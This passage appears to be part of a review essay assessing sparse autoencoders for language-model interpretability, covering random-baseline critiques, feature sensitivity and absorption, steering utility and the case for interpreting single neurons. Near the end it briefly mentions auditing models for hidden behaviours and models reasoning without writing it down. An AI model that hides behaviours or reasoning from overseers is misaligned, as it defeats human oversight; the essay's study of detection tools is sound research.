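The paper's abstract reports that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, at 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoders on all three measures. The frozen decoder produced the probing score but does badly at editing. The soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing, produced the editing score and apparently the interpretability score too, since the main text gives it 0.88 for interpretability.

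The word "match" also overstates how well the frozen autoencoders did. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with frozen ones 30 times on each score, across three layers of two models. The trained one was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the two versions are equally good.

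The editing scores from the other two layers are hard to use because no autoencoder did much better than an edit that changes nothing. Trained autoencoders scored 0.51 to 0.53, and frozen ones scored 0.48 to 0.52.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In other words, training can produce

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, each of length 1. Training chooses u freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The calculation shows that the decoder can't copy the feature exactly. It can still get quite close, because a direction that starts perpendicular to the feature can turn until their cosine similarity is 0.6. The nearest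 of the random starting directions would typically manage only about 0.1.

Their further tests suggest that small turns matter. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the editing score was 0.68. A completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random start scored 0.56 and the trained one 0.72, so allowing that small turn closed about three-quarters of the gap. This fraction is rough because the scores vary by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs, but explained variance shows a similar jump. The soft-frozen decoder is better thought of as a restricted autoencoder than as a random one.

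A further problem with the interpretability result is that the score depends only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. Its score of 0.88 shows that restricting the decoder barely changes the score. The version with a frozen encoder is a fairer test of random activation patterns, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

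In partial reply, Korznikov and colleagues report that one ordinary autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 in the first 5% of its training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starts. It ended at 0.86. They suspect, but don't claim to have confirmed, that trained autoencoders also work largely by choosing well among nearly random directions. They may be right, but an early plateau is equally compatible with small changes in direction accounting for most of what training adds.

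The frozen decoder's probing score of 0.69 is the strongest of the three results, because its directions are random apart from following the overall spread of Gemma's activity. Its encoder is still trained, but the result undermines the inference that directions are meaningful because they probe well. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will track any given concept by chance. The researcher then picks the feature that tracks it best.

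### Features that miss their own concept

A feature's description can predict its activity well in the usual test and still be misleading. Suppose a feature described as "harmful requests" is active only on harmful requests, but on just a fifth of them. The test draws its positive examples from texts that activate the feature, so they are all harmful requests, and its negative examples at random, so hardly any of them are. A judge using the description to predict which examples activate the feature scores close to 100%, because the harmful requests that the feature misses almost never appear in the test.

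In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features activate on texts similar to those already known to activate them. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it and had the model write 10 similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that also activated it. In an autoencoder with a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

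That is only about 6%, but it probably understates the problem. Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly 80% of the 10,000 features they sampled, because those features were too rare or did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in autoencoders with more features, which rebuild representations best.

A text may fail to activate a feature because the language model wrote a poor example. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 of the failed texts, mixed with real activating texts and unrelated ones, without saying which was which. People rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so the examples were evidently fine. The automated interpretability judge was less reliable. When Tian and colleagues read features with high sensitivity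 but low interpretability scores, they found most of them interpretable and attributed the low scores to noise.

One cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for "short" already includes that information. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *C2R* that the usual training objectives encourage this. Suppose a word needs a strength of 3 for "starts with S" and 4 for everything else about the word, along perpendicular directions. A penalty on total strength is 3 + 4 = 7 for two separate features, but √(3² + 4²) = 5 for a single feature along the combined direction, which reconstructs the word equally well. A limit on the number of active features also favours the single feature, because using one instead of two leaves room for another.

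They add a penalty, computed over many inputs at once, that rises when the autoencoder spreads one concept over several similar features. They report less absorption without worse reconstruction. This helps with one known fault, but it doesn't show that the repaired features are the model's own, because the penalty rewards consistency and an autoencoder could be consistent about the wrong features.

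### Whether interpretable features are more useful

Many people want interpretable features so they can steer a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and ranked them by average interpretability and by how well their features steered the models. They used a language model to judge whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

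The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30. If one picks two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by about 50% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. The study compared whole autoencoders, so a clear description might still help someone choose among features within a single autoencoder. But an autoencoder's interpretability score is a poor substitute for testing whether its features steer the model.

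Even features that do steer a model need to be compared with simpler methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark on making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Directions computed by subtracting average representations scored 84.5, while the same subtraction on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In text classification, autoencoder features outperformed a probe on the last token's representation, but much of the advantage disappeared when researchers gave the ordinary probe a better way of combining tokens.

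### Back to single neurons

Autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret, but several groups now dispute that. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its best-known examples of superposition, including one he helped to find. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

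Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity one includes. One of his neurons began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He thinks the later responses grew naturally from the first, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs. A blind test would help by having people judge whether texts belong together without knowing whether they come from one neuron or several.

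Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion from Goodfire. In another Qwen model, setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised blocks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but that test used random text for comparison, so it has the same limitation as the test for autoencoder features. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description alone. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. They also concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

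*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looks at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

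*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, tests the sparsity claim on 23 open models. To stay within the same 2.9% limit, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if each part is clear. This objection doesn't count against the claim that single neurons are interpretable, and a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that people turned to interpretability partly to explain behaviour in unexpected situations, and that averages over ordinary text may not represent those situations.

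Neurons have one clear advantage over autoencoder features. Because neurons are parts of the model, researchers have to defend only their descriptions of them, whereas with an autoencoder they must also defend the features themselves. But the neuron results don't settle whether autoencoders are needed elsewhere. Most of the autoencoders discussed here were built for the residual stream, the running representation to which every layer adds its output, and it has no neurons of its own. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, which has much more to compress, but not in the neurons. If that is right, both camps could be correct about different parts of the model.

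### Which claims survive

The claim that autoencoders capture learned structure in representations is fairly well supported. In every comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, the trained autoencoder reconstructed the representations better than the frozen versions did. Some defenders add that features may carry meaning in groups rather than individually. When probes could use five features instead of one, the trained autoencoder beat the best frozen version in all six comparisons, by 3 to 8%. Korznikov and colleagues consider these gaps small. They also object that people label and steer features individually, so meaning that exists only in groups would not justify those uses.

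Claims about what a particular feature responds to can also be justified if someone tests the description on texts chosen to be difficult. For a feature described as "harmful requests", these would include harmful requests unlike the original examples and harmless ones that sound alarming. An average score over thousands of features doesn't show whether the description of one feature is accurate.

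Features remain useful for exploration, when nobody knows what to look for. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of a known concept, so it can find candidate concepts that nobody had thought of. This fits the earlier results, in which features helped agents uncover one hidden behaviour in AuditBench but gave no reliable help in Pando. Candidates take little work to check, so they can be worth having even if many are wrong.

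Evidence for a causal claim requires a careful edit. Replacing a representation with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction changes two things at once, the feature and everything the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where h is the original representation, D holds the decoder's directions, and z and z′ are the strengths before and after the edit. If the behaviour changes, and equally large edits along other directions don't change it, the feature's direction can influence the model. Whether the model normally relies on it is a further question, for the reasons that Makelov and colleagues gave about patching.

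The ambitious claim, that the features are the units the model computes with, lacks adequate support. The usual scores can't establish it, because random networks and partly random autoencoders do well on several of them. Most designs also failed to find planted features, even with the right settings. These results don't prove the claim false. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders. A design that clearly beat all three of their baselines and recovered rare planted features would make a better case for the claim. Fewer people may now be trying to make that case. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models completely into interpretable components, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has shifted towards work that can help with safety within 18 months. His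 reasons mostly concern urgency, including that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down.
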